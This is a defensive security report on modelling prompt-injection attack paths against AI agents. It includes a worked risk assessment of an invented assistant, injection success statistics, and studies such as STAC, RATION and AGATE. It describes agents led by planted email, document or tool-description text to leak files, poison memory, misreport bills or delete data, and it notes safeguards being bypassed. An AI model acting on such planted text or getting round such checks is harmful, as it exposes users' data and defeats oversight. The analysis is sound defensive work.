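A small graph can contain too many paths to list. If an attack has 20 stages with two alternatives at each, the graph has only 40 steps but over a million paths. An earlier version of MulVAL listed paths one by one, and the number became unmanageable on a real network of 20 machines. ATAG's algorithm also lists every path, so it could have the same problem with a large application.

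Analysts can usually check whether a harmful outcome is reachable, examine one path to it, fix that path and check again, without listing every path. Loops don't interfere with this check, because repeating a loop adds no new facts.

Grouping similar machines or users reduces the work further. The original MulVAL paper suggests that a network of 12,000 machines may contain only a dozen kinds, so an analyst could model one machine of each kind, though the paper leaves open exactly when this is safe. Similarly, 500 employees who use the same assistant with the same permissions could count as one user. The finance director, whose assistant can open the payroll, would need a separate entry.

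The assumption that attackers never lose anything they have gained fits agents less well than networks. Planted text can drop out of a full context window, and a program may block an agent from sending mail for the rest of a session after the agent reads a web page. A simple graph would still show a path from the web page to the outgoing mail. This false alarm is safer than a missed path, but it makes a useful control look worthless. The analyst can correct the graph by modelling the session as two agents, one that can send mail but has read nothing untrusted, and one that has read the web page but can't send mail.

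### Combinations that no rule covers

A program finds only the combinations that its rules allow. An agent with a shell could upload a file in dozens of ways, and nobody will write a rule for each. This problem is especially serious for ATAG because its rules are written for specific attacks, such as putting a model under stress. More general rules stay useful for longer, because a rule that an agent with a shell can send data out also covers upload methods nobody has thought of yet.

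The analyst can also model undiscovered weaknesses. MulVAL can add a hypothetical flaw to each program in turn and check whether the attacker could then break the security policy. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of program, this took 12 seconds for single flaws and 273 seconds for pairs. An analyst could do the same for an agent by assuming that a supposedly harmless tool can send data out. This identifies which surprises would matter most, but it doesn't predict what the model will do.

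### Missing facts

One missing fact can hide a whole attack path. In the ATAG paper, the printed list of facts for the email application omits which model the categorising agent uses. The rules for that agent require this fact, so the data leakage can't be derived from the list. The published graph does show the leakage, so the researchers probably included the fact in their analysis and left it out of the appendix by accident. If a company's own records had such a gap, the analysis would miss the path without any warning.

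Collecting facts automatically helps, but each method covers only part of a system. AgentFlow reads an agent's code, but the crucial fact at Cline was that the issue-sorting job shared a cache with the release job. An analyst who is unsure about a permission can enter it as granted and mark it as unconfirmed. This will produce more false alarms, but each one identifies a permission that somebody should check.

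## Ranking paths and choosing controls: a worked assessment

A search for attack paths can find more than a company can fix at once. Someone then has to decide which path is the most dangerous and which control would do the most good for its cost. The assistant in this worked example and all the numbers about it are invented to illustrate the method.

The assistant works for the employees of an engineering company. It reads their mail, some of which comes from strangers, and documents the company shares with its suppliers. It can search 40,000 company files, save notes to a memory that it loads in later sessions, show links in its answers, and send mail.

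The assessment follows the order of Schneider's eight-step procedure for agents, which has three phases: discover the paths, formalise them, and challenge the controls. This is one practitioner's procedure, and he sells assessments based on it. He cites a study in which practitioners found attack trees that include defences easy to understand, but he has no data on whether his procedure finds more attacks than others do.

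### Discovering the paths

Schneider first divides the system into five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents. He then lists the entry points in each zone and follows a concrete attack from that zone through the others.

The invented assistant has two entry points for outsiders, the mailbox and the supplier documents. Its tools are file search and outgoing mail, and its memory is the store of saved notes. The fifth zone is empty because there is only one agent. None of the five zones covers what the assistant shows on the screen, so an analyst who only filled in the zones could overlook the links it displays. Schneider recommends checking answers for outside links, but he treats this as a control, not as a place to search for paths.

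To keep the goals concrete, he writes each as an "evil user story" with an attacker, a goal and an impact. One for this assistant could be, "As a stranger who can send mail, I want the assistant to put a contract into a link, so that I can sell it to a competitor." If nobody can name the attacker, he considers the story a worry and not yet a threat.

The analyst finds two paths this way:

- Path A: A stranger emails an employee, who asks the assistant to summarise the inbox. The model follows an instruction in the email, searches the company's files, and puts what it finds into the address of a link. The employee clicks the link, which delivers the data to the stranger's server.
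- Path B: Someone at a supplier adds an instruction to a shared document. The model follows it and saves a note to copy an outside address into any mail about prices. Weeks later, the employee asks the assistant to mail a price list, and the attacker gets a copy.

The entry points and endings can also swap places, so a full assessment would include more paths than these two.

### Formalising the paths

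In the second phase, Schneider draws the worst paths as attack trees. He labels each step with a risk from a list by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and looks up matching requirements in AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. OWASP's own table of matches "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", as path B shows. One of the main requirements for memory poisoning is logging, which would help staff find the planted note but wouldn't stop the assistant from saving it.

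The analyst can now estimate how likely each path is. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of the whole path is a product:

```
P(path) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …
```

The vertical bar means "given that". An attempt begins when the assistant reads the planted text, so an email it never opens doesn't count.

| Path (invented numbers) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | One attempt |
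|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model follows the email: 0.20 | The search finds something worth stealing: 0.90 | The employee clicks the link: 0.50 | 0.09 |
| B | The model follows the document: 0.20 | It saves the note: 0.25 | It later mails the attacker a copy: 0.40 | 0.02 |

Step 2 of path A gets 0.90 because a model that has already accepted a stranger's instruction will probably carry out the search as well. If the analyst instead used the general chance that planted text can make the model search, say 0.20 again, path A would come out at 0.02, the same as path B.

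These numbers measure only likelihood. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) proposes deriving a path's likelihood from all its steps and its impact from the goal at the root of the tree. Path A's impact then depends on what the 40,000 files contain, and path B's depends on the mail the employee sends before someone finds the note.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with a chance of (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

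```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Over 20 attempts, path A has a 1 − 0.91^20, or about 85%, chance of succeeding at least once. Path B, with a 2% chance per attempt, has a 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, chance.

But attempts are often not independent. If they all succeed or fail together, 20 attempts are no better than one, and path A stays at 9%. That extreme isn't very realistic here, because 20 employees won't all click or all ignore a link. Suppose instead that the attacker sends 20 employees the same email, and that the model either follows this wording every time or never does, while each employee still decides separately whether to click. The chance of at least one theft is then about 20%, because the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the wording works.

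The average number of thefts is 1.8 in all three cases. If the attempts are independent, the company should expect one or two thefts. If they are fully dependent, it will probably have none, but there is a 9% chance of 20. The analyst should therefore ask what the attempts have in common, such as the model, the wording or the employee. An attacker who writes a new email each time gets closer to the 85% chance of at least one theft, and one who learns from failures can exceed it because p rises with each attempt.

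Test results also show that repeated attempts aren't independent. In a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that November 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would give about 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The formula is therefore fairly close for 10 attempts but much too high for 100, presumably because some targets in the test were much harder than others.

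Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to allow for this. They studied jailbreaks with sets of harmful questions. They assume that each question has its own chance of success, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From n attempts per question, they estimate the success rate after a larger number N:

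```
rate(N) = 1 − (1 − rate(n)) × (n / N)^α
```

The exponent α comes from the test data. When many questions are nearly impossible to break, α is small and the success rate rises slowly. With 100 attempts per question, the method predicted the rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) A rough fit to Gray Swan's last two figures gives an α of about 0.25, which extrapolates to a success rate of about 79% after 1,000 attempts. The formula still needs testing on injections in mail.

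Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text was less successful than a rival on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The ranking of paths can change in the same way, so an analyst should rank them at the number of attempts the company expects to face.

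*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that attack graphs often need strong independence assumptions. It instead uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the chance of one event depends on others. For the invented assistant, such a diagram could have one node for "the model follows this kind of wording", with arrows to all 20 attempts.

### Comparing the controls

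The company is considering four controls. The percentages are for 20 independent attempts on each path.

| Control (invented numbers) | Path A | Path B | Files within reach of path A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 33% | 40,000 |
| A filter that halves step 1 | 60% | 18% | 40,000 |
| Blocking outside links | 0% | 33% | – |
| Approval for outgoing mail, if the approver notices half of the bad ones | 85% | 18% | 40,000 |
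| Limiting search to 200 files | 85% | 33% | 200 |

The filter is the only control that makes both paths less likely. It halves the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker can make up for much of that by trying 20 times, so the likelihood of Path A falls only from 85% to 60%.

Blocking outside links removes path A but not path B, which doesn't use a link. The block causes little inconvenience if employees rarely need the assistant to show them outside websites.

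The benefit of requiring approval for outgoing mail depends on how many bad messages the approver notices. Someone who approves everything leaves path B at 33%, while someone who notices four out of five bad messages lowers it to about 8%.

Limiting search to 200 files, such as those for the employee's current project, leaves the likelihood of path A unchanged and cuts its reach to 0.5%. An analyst who ranked controls by likelihood alone would see no benefit in this control. The harm may fall by less than the reach, though, because files from a current project are probably more valuable than average. If the 200 files contained nothing worth stealing, step 2 would also become less likely.

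Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance by staff at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. The guidance recommends limiting each search to what the user may open, before any result reaches the context window. That would be a good minimum for this company, but it may not reduce the reach much if every employee can open most of the 40,000 files.

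*MATRA* (2026), a method its developers tried on OpenClaw, would use broad levels such as low, moderate and high instead of percentages. It combines the likelihood and impact of each harm into a rating, then considers both the easiest path, path A, and the total exposure across all feasible paths. If attempts on A and B are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90%. Total exposure matters more when several paths have similar chances of success, because blocking the easiest one then achieves little.

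When a company can't afford every control, choosing among them is an optimisation problem. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), which tests how well language models write programs for such problems, describes a common version. Each step in a graph has a chance of success, each control multiplies some of these chances by a factor below 1, and the program must find the best set of controls within a budget. If the company can afford only two of its four controls, there are six pairs to compare. Blocking links combined with either the filter or approval removes path A and leaves path B at a likelihood of 18%. The pair with approval is the riskier choice because it relies on the guess that the approver notices half of the bad messages.

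### Challenging the controls

In the third phase, Schneider asks what happens if a control fails, if someone sets it up wrongly, or if the attacker knows about it and adapts.

An attacker who knows that the company blocks outside links could use the assistant's other exit channel, email replies. In this third path, path C, a stranger's email again makes the model search the files, but the employee then asks the assistant to reply, and the reply contains the stolen text. With the same invented probabilities for the first two steps and 0.10 for the last, a single attempt has a 0.018 chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is about 30%. Blocking links therefore removes path A but does not prevent the theft of files by email.

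The link block may also have a gap, as Copilot's protections did in EchoLeak. Suppose the analyst estimates a 10% chance that the attacker knows of such a gap. The gap exists either for all 20 attempts or for none, so the analyst should multiply the overall chance of success by 0.10 once, which gives 8.5% for path A. Applying the 0.10 to each attempt instead would nearly double the result, to 16.5%.

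Approval raises a different problem, because people who see many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Schneider suggests increasing scrutiny automatically when the approval rate exceeds 95%. But malicious messages surely make up less than 5% of the total in normal use, so a careful approver would exceed that rate too. It would be better to mix in test messages with a wrong recipient and count how many the approver catches. This would also replace the guess of one half with a measurement.

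Schneider's last step is to check each type of session for the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. The invented assistant combines all three whenever it answers a question about the inbox, and none of the four controls fully prevents this. The company could instead have one session read outside mail and another search the files.

If the company adopts all four controls, the ranking changes:

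| Path (invented numbers) | Before | After | What an attacker could still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 6% | 200 files, if the link block has a gap |
| B | 33% | 10% | Mail about prices until someone finds the note |
| C | 30% | 9% | 200 files |

Path A was the most likely of the three and is now the least likely. Path B is still at 10%, so the next control would be to stop the assistant from saving notes in any session that has read an outsider's text. Employees would then have to enter such notes themselves. Schneider also wants at least two independent controls on every high-priority step. The approver is the only control on outgoing mail, so the company could add a list of permitted recipients.

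The managers still have to decide whether the results in the last two columns are acceptable. The analyst can tell them how much each control reduces the risk, but they must judge how much a stolen contract would matter to the company.

### Where real estimates come from

For a real assistant, the most useful estimates come from repeated tests on the product itself, with its own instructions, tools and filters. If the model follows 20 of 100 test emails, the best estimate for step 1 is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 13% and 29%. The chance that path A succeeds at least once in 20 independent attempts is then between 71% and 94%. The analyst should report this range, because 85% alone would imply much more precision than the data support.

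Fixed test emails tend to underestimate attack success rates because real attackers adapt. Anthropic therefore tested its browser agent with an attacker that could make 100 attempts in each environment and adjust to the results. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded with no safeguards outside the model, 7.6% with the old safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. The old safeguards thus reduced successful attacks by about 5%, and the improved ones by over 80%. A company that assumes its filter will halve the success rate of the first step could easily be overestimating or underestimating the filter.

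The attack success rate also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

Incident data, such as the 36 attacks that Brodt and colleagues collected, don't provide a success rate because nobody knows how many attempts failed. A company's own logs can partly fill this gap if they record blocked attempts as well as successful ones.

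Model developers differ in how much they publish about injection rates. A VentureBeat comparison from around mid-2026 found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of use and several numbers of attempts, OpenAI reported a single score for one kind of use, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. An analyst whose assistant runs on one of those models has even more reason to test it directly.

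These estimates go out of date whenever the model changes. In one of Anthropic's tests without safeguards, 31.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against its successor, Opus 5, which was released about two months later. Both models had extended thinking switched on. In the same test, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5, the lowest rate in the test.

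The order of the models also depends on the test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes benchmark results in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5. In the other test, attackers succeeded more often against Opus 5. A company moving from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 couldn't tell from these figures whether the first step of an attack path against it would become more or less likely.

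An attack success rate of zero in testing does not mean the true rate is zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these count as 129 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker making 20 independent attempts would have a 37% chance of succeeding at least once.

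In the invented assistant, paths A and B happen to start with the same 0.20, so a new model that reduced both to 0.02 would cut path A to about 17% and path B to about 4% without changing their order. The reach of the file search wouldn't change either. The company should repeat its tests after every model update, but it wouldn't have to redo the whole assessment.

### RATION: measuring risk while the agent works

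This kind of assessment estimates risk before an attack. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) proposes measuring risk during each task and stopping the agent when it becomes too high. The researchers, from the AI company Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University, call the general approach quantitative risk-based access control.

They argue that checks on single actions can miss harm that accumulates, such as when planted text makes an agent keep restarting a service so that the service stays offline.

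Before a task starts, a language model reads the user's request and turns any limits in it into rules, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum of two messages. It also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. For each category, RATION has a list of the tools that earlier tasks used and thresholds for three quantities:

- the number of tool calls;
- the number of calls that change something or contact an outside party;
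- the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Each threshold is the 95th percentile of earlier tasks. A conventional program then checks every tool call. It blocks any call that breaks a rule from the request or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed a threshold, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by half.

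RATION's three quantities measure how unusual the agent's activity is, which is much easier to count than how dangerous it is. A call that mails out the payroll adds as much to them as one that mails out the lunch menu. RATION has no single risk score and doesn't multiply likelihood by harm.

#### Results on four benchmarks

Du and colleagues tested RATION with indirect injections on four public benchmarks. The largest, DTap, covers 14 fields of work, and an automated attacker wrote its injections.

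| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed, without → with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

None of the 13 other defences in the comparison had both fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks under attack than RATION. For instance, a filter that removes tools cut the attack success rate on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks. RATION increased token use by about a third in one part of DTap.

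The near-zero results come from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Du and colleagues chose the model for each benchmark partly so that enough attacks would succeed without a defence. On DTap, where they used the newer GPT-5.4, about one attack in six still succeeded.

They also switched on the parts of RATION one at a time. On AgentDyn, the rules for single actions cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%, the user's total limits cut it to 9.1%, the list of tools to 5.9%, and the thresholds from past tasks to 1.4%. But the thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%, and on the telecom part of DTap they didn't reduce successful attacks at all. Most of the protection therefore comes from holding the agent to what the user asked for, and the thresholds, the most novel part of the design, add less.

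#### Adaptive attackers and the invented assistant

On the telecom tasks, 6.4% of the benchmark's own attacks got past RATION. Du and colleagues then let two automated attackers study the defence and make up to 200 attempts per task, which raised the rate to 12.0% and 15.7%. All of these successes used altered tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. In one, a billing tool's description included a false rule to round amounts up, so the agent correctly retrieved a bill of $75.89 but told the user it was $80. When the researchers restored the genuine descriptions before each task and let the attackers try again, the rate fell to 1.2%.

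RATION would probably help the invented company with path B. If the employee names one recipient for the price list, it should block a message with a second address, as long as the rule also covers copied recipients. On path A, it could block the file search if earlier requests for summaries never used that tool. But if the search goes through, RATION won't catch the link, because it checks tool calls, not the text of the agent's answers.

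The thresholds also need a history of normal work. In the experiments, this history came from running the benchmarks' own requests without attacks, and those requests resemble the test tasks more closely than a new company's logs would. When Du and colleagues used model-generated tasks for the history instead, the share of ASB tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. The guidance from Amazon and SANS recommends collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning this kind of detection. If an attacker's planted note is already in the assistant's memory during those 30 days, the extra messages it causes become part of what RATION treats as normal.

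## Attack paths compared with lists of vulnerabilities

Most companies that start looking for attack paths already have lists of vulnerabilities. Their developers have asked what could go wrong with each component, and their scanners report known flaws with severity scores. An analyst who wants to add attack path analysis has to explain what these lists miss.

### STRIDE, OWASP and CVE

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the late 1990s. A team draws the system's components and the data flows between them, marks the trust boundaries, and asks about each kind of threat in each place. For an assistant's mail tool, the questions could be:

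| Threat | Question about the mail tool |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could someone pretend to be the assistant and call the tool? |
| Tampering | Could someone change a message on its way out? |
| Repudiation | Could someone send a message without leaving a record of who asked for it? |
| Information disclosure | Could a message carry data to someone who shouldn't see them? |
| Denial of service | Could someone overload the tool so that it stops working? |
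| Elevation of privilege | Could someone who has no right to send mail get the tool to do it for them? |

Threat modeling produces a list of threats that developers can deal with before release. Leath and Huang (2026) say in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that this works well for conventional software, where trust boundaries are fairly fixed. In an agent, however, the model decides during each task which boundaries to cross.

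OWASP publishes two lists of ten risks, one for applications built on language models and one, from December 2025, for agents. The agent list covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, abuse of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Such lists give developers, auditors and customers common names for these problems. They describe risks in general, so each team still has to find where they occur in its own product.

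CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public register that gives each disclosed flaw in a product its own number. CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to act, and how much data the flaw exposes. These records are mainly for people who run software. An administrator can check, manually or with a scanner, whether the company uses an affected version and then install the fix. The base score is the same for everyone, but optional fields can adjust it to a company's circumstances.

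### The argument for paths

The case for adding attack paths to these lists has four premises:

1. Serious harm often takes several steps.
2. Each step may be permitted behaviour, in which case there is no flaw to list.
3. How much a flaw matters depends on what an attacker can reach through it.
4. The best place to stop an attack may be far from the flaw.

If these claims are true, a company that works through its list of vulnerabilities from the highest score down could leave a dangerous path open. Schneider goes further in *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?*, arguing that component-based threat modelling often treats attacks as isolated events, while attackers plan them as campaigns.

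One of Schneider's invented scenarios has four AI customer-service agents. A customer hides an instruction in a support ticket. The agent that receives tickets passes the instruction on, and it reaches an agent that can change accounts and move money. A supervising agent records everything as legitimate because all the messages followed the normal procedure. He assigns the steps of this attack to six of the ten OWASP risks. If a company gave each risk to a different person, six people could be working on the same attack without knowing it.

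The scenario illustrates the premises but isn't evidence for them. Two papers have tested whether harmless-looking steps can add up to harm.

### STAC: an attack made of ordinary requests

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that attacks agents through sequences of ordinary requests. In its example, a user asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive to save space. The user then asks it to delete the original, since the archive has the same content, and finally to delete all ZIP files because they are probably old downloads. Someone could have a good reason for each request, but together they lead the agent to destroy the only copy of the application.

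The program creates an attack in four stages:

1. A language model plans a chain of two to six tool calls, of which only the last may be harmful in itself.
2. The program runs each call in a test environment and corrects the ones that fail.
3. A second model writes harmless-looking user requests that would lead to every call except the last. The program combines these requests with the calls and their results into a conversation history.
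4. The program gives this history to the agent under attack and has up to three turns to get it to make the last call.

Li and colleagues produced 483 attacks in simulated settings such as banking and travel, and tested them on agents using eight language models from 2024 and 2025. The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, and only one model had an attack success rate below 90%. The agents refused in fewer than 4% of cases. A judging model rated fewer than 2% of the attacker's requests as harmful when given each one individually.

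The tests behind these rates favor the attacker, who is the agent's own user and knows all its tools and data. The agent also didn't make the earlier calls itself, because the program had written that part of the conversation in advance. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could also forge a history, for instance after taking over an account. That is possible, but the 91.2% is still the success rate for the last step, not the whole chain.

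When the program asked for the last call in a single request, without the history, the success rate on 390 of the attacks fell from 95.1% to 72.8%. The agents therefore made most of these calls even without the history, but the earlier steps can still be necessary for the harm. In the patent example, deleting all ZIP files would destroy nothing important if the agent hadn't first compressed the document and deleted the original.

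A smaller test used real file and browser tools. The attacker could see only the tools' descriptions and had to discover the rest. Attacks planned as chains succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for improvised ones. This is better evidence that planning a chain helps, but the test covered only 32 matched tasks and one model, GPT-4.1.

STAC shows that nearly every step of a harmful sequence can look harmless. It doesn't measure how common such sequences are, because the researchers designed the program to produce them.

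### AGATE: authority and the origin of data

In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied attacks based partly on real incidents. AGATE is a program outside the model that checks whether someone with the authority to allow an agent's tool call has done so, and where the data in the call came from.

Their opening example shows why they check both. Maintenance notes include an instruction for an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, which is an entry in the internet's public address directory. The value is really a secret key, and whoever controls the domain can then read it. Reading a file and updating a DNS record are both routine, so a check that examined each action separately could allow both.

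The September 2026 paper is based on 153 attack records. Some of the attacks have only one step, and a record can also describe an attack that the agent refused. For the last part of the collection, Zhang and colleagues tested 20 candidates and kept the 14 that worked in at least one of two agent programs. The collection therefore can't be used to estimate how often real attacks take several steps.

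A comparison of two groups of attacks, both run without AGATE, is more informative. In the first group, the attacker's purpose was visible in the text. The second group used routine wording, and the danger came from the combination of steps.

| Presentation | Runs | Agent carried out the attack | Agent did the task without the attack | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible purpose | 46 | 26% | 22% | 52% |
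| Routine wording | 52 | 44% | 35% | 17% |

In the remaining two runs, the agent did nothing. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because the groups contain different attacks and the researchers judged one group by hand and the other mostly by fixed criteria. Still, the gap is what one would expect if models find attacks harder to recognise when every instruction looks like normal work.

Checking the origin of data can block harmless actions and miss attacks. In six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks, AGATE blocked at least one call, mostly because the agent was legitimately reusing text it had read. In a test with a simulated mailbox, AGATE blocked a call that would have led to permanent deletion, but the agent rewrote the call's parameters and AGATE allowed the next call. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested whether AGATE's decision changes when an attacker divides the same attack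 into different steps.

These studies and EchoLeak, in which several of the steps were permitted, support the second premise well. The first premise has weaker support, because the evidence shows that serious harm can take several steps but not that it often does. Showing that would require a sample that wasn't selected for long attacks.

### What a flaw leads to

Support for the third premise long predates language models. In Ou and colleagues' network analysis with MulVAL, only one of four vulnerabilities gave an outsider a path to users' files.

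For example, Leath and Huang ran their tool, TITO, on an agent that could use a shell, files, the web, a database and outgoing notifications. TITO reads a program's code and classifies threats with an extended version of STRIDE. It found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. The threat it ranked most severe was that the agent sends its OpenAI key to an outside server in its request headers. Programs normally log in to OpenAI this way, so if the server belongs to OpenAI, the threat may not have needed fixing.

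In four other findings, all of medium severity, data passed from one component to another without a check. TITO connected them into a path in which a user's message influences the model, the model's output goes straight to the tools, and the tools can run commands and send data out. Someone fixing the findings in order of severity would probably have left these four for later, although together they could let anyone who can send the agent a message run commands on its server.

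TITO's developers produced this demonstration, and they don't report what a team using only STRIDE would have concluded about the same agent. Connecting the findings also may not reduce the work, since TITO produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent.

The fourth premise is true of some attacks. At Cline, giving the issue-sorting and release jobs separate caches would have broken the path without any change to the model. But a control far from the flaw can fail. Schneider suggests that a single list of approved network addresses would cover EchoLeak and two other attacks. Copilot already had a list of approved domains, and EchoLeak got the data out through one of them.

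No published study seems to have compared attack path analysis with vulnerability lists on the same system under controlled conditions. The practical evidence for attack paths comes mostly from demonstrations by people who already prefer them. A fair test could give several teams the same agent and amount of time, with some analysing it component by component and others looking for paths. The organisers would plant both isolated flaws and flaws that combine into multistep attacks, then count misses and false alarms.

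### Objections

#### STRIDE already covers data flows

STRIDE covers data flows and trust boundaries as well as single components, and a team can use attack trees to connect the threats it finds. If the team asks who could get the mail tool to send a message, it may well trace the answer back to a stranger's email.

This objection is correct, and Schneider accepts most of it. He presents his method as an addition to traditional threat modelling and says that STRIDE still works for individual components. A team that traces a threat back to its source is doing path analysis, whatever it calls the method. But if the final document has one entry under "information disclosure" and another under "elevation of privilege" without recording the connection, the manager who sets priorities may not notice that they belong to the same attack.

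Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also emphasizes the connections between components. According to this guidance, teams often see failures where one component meets another, and less often at the most obvious boundaries. The guidance gives no figures, but its emphasis is notable because STRIDE originated at Microsoft.

#### Lists are easier to act on

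The best argument for keeping lists of vulnerabilities is probably that each vulnerability usually has an owner, who can release a patch, and a test that shows whether the patch worked. But an attack path can run through the work of five teams, each of which can reasonably say that the problem lies with one of the others.

A company can reduce the problem by giving every step an owner and making one person responsible for the whole path. It can also automate some of the testing with TITO, which can run whenever a developer proposes a code change and report only the threats that the change adds. Leath and Huang say that developers then start to think about security earlier, but they provide no measurements. Tests triggered by code changes would miss changes made elsewhere, such as an administrator giving the agent access to another folder.

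#### A path model omits unknown steps

An analyst can't include a step that nobody has thought of, and a missing fact can hide an entire attack path. But vulnerability lists have the same gap, since a scanner reports only the kinds of flaw it is built to detect.

The objection is stronger when a company uses attack paths to justify leaving flaws unfixed. The administrators in the MulVAL study left the other three vulnerabilities unfixed on this basis, which was safe only as long as the model was complete and the network didn't change. When a fix takes little work, a company should usually make it even if no known path uses the flaw.

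Unknown steps are also a reason to prefer controls that remove an ability. If an agent has no way to reach the payroll system, an attacker who steers the agent by an unknown method still can't use it to reach that system.

#### Curing prompt injection would remove most paths

Most of the attacks on agents described so far depend on the model following planted text. If developers could prevent this, they would break all those paths at once and would have no need to trace each one separately.

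No such cure exists. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attackers who adapted to each defence. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had been much too easy. Zhang and colleagues cite this study as a reason to test defences against informed attackers, but they have not yet tested AGATE this way.

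More recent results are mixed. Some 2026 models resist injections much better than their predecessors, and Opus 5 withstood every attack in one browser test, though this doesn't make it immune. Permission prompts outside the model have also failed. According to the AI Central newsletter article *Open Sesame!*, Anthropic updated its Chrome extension in May 2026 to ask for permission before sensitive actions. Researchers at the security company LayerX bypassed the prompts within three hours by switching the extension to a mode that doesn't ask.

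In STAC, the defensive prompt that worked best at first told the agent to weigh harms against benefits before each call. It reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6% on the first turn, but by the third turn the rate was back at 86.7%. When the researchers gave the attacking program the exact defensive prompt, its success rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points across the four prompts they tested. The program had started to produce arguments against the defence, which made it more conspicuous. Knowing a defence therefore doesn't help every attacker, although a better one might have ignored the prompt and carried on as before.

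A perfect defense against prompt injection would be extremely valuable, but it would leave some attack paths open. The attacker in STAC is the user, so there is no planted text for the model to ignore. The thieves who took Drift's tokens never had to mislead a model, and neither does a browser extension that forges a user's click. Companies would still need to know what their agents can reach.

### Five embedded browsers

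Findings from October 2026 show how differently people can treat the same attack. Several AI coding assistants now contain a small browser, which lets the agent preview a project or read a web page. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes how Forever Security, the company that found the file in the Downloads folder, tested five of these browsers. Each broke one of three rules that ordinary browsers follow: a page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows.

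| Product | What happened | Situation on 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page got the agent to run a command | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could choose the address shown above it | Fixed on 13 October |
| Codex | A local file could read the rest of the disk | No fix, and no answer from OpenAI |
| VS Code | A local file could read the rest of the disk | No fix, after Microsoft declined the report |
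| Claude Desktop | A local file could read the rest of the disk | Apparently fixed, though Anthropic declined Forever's report |

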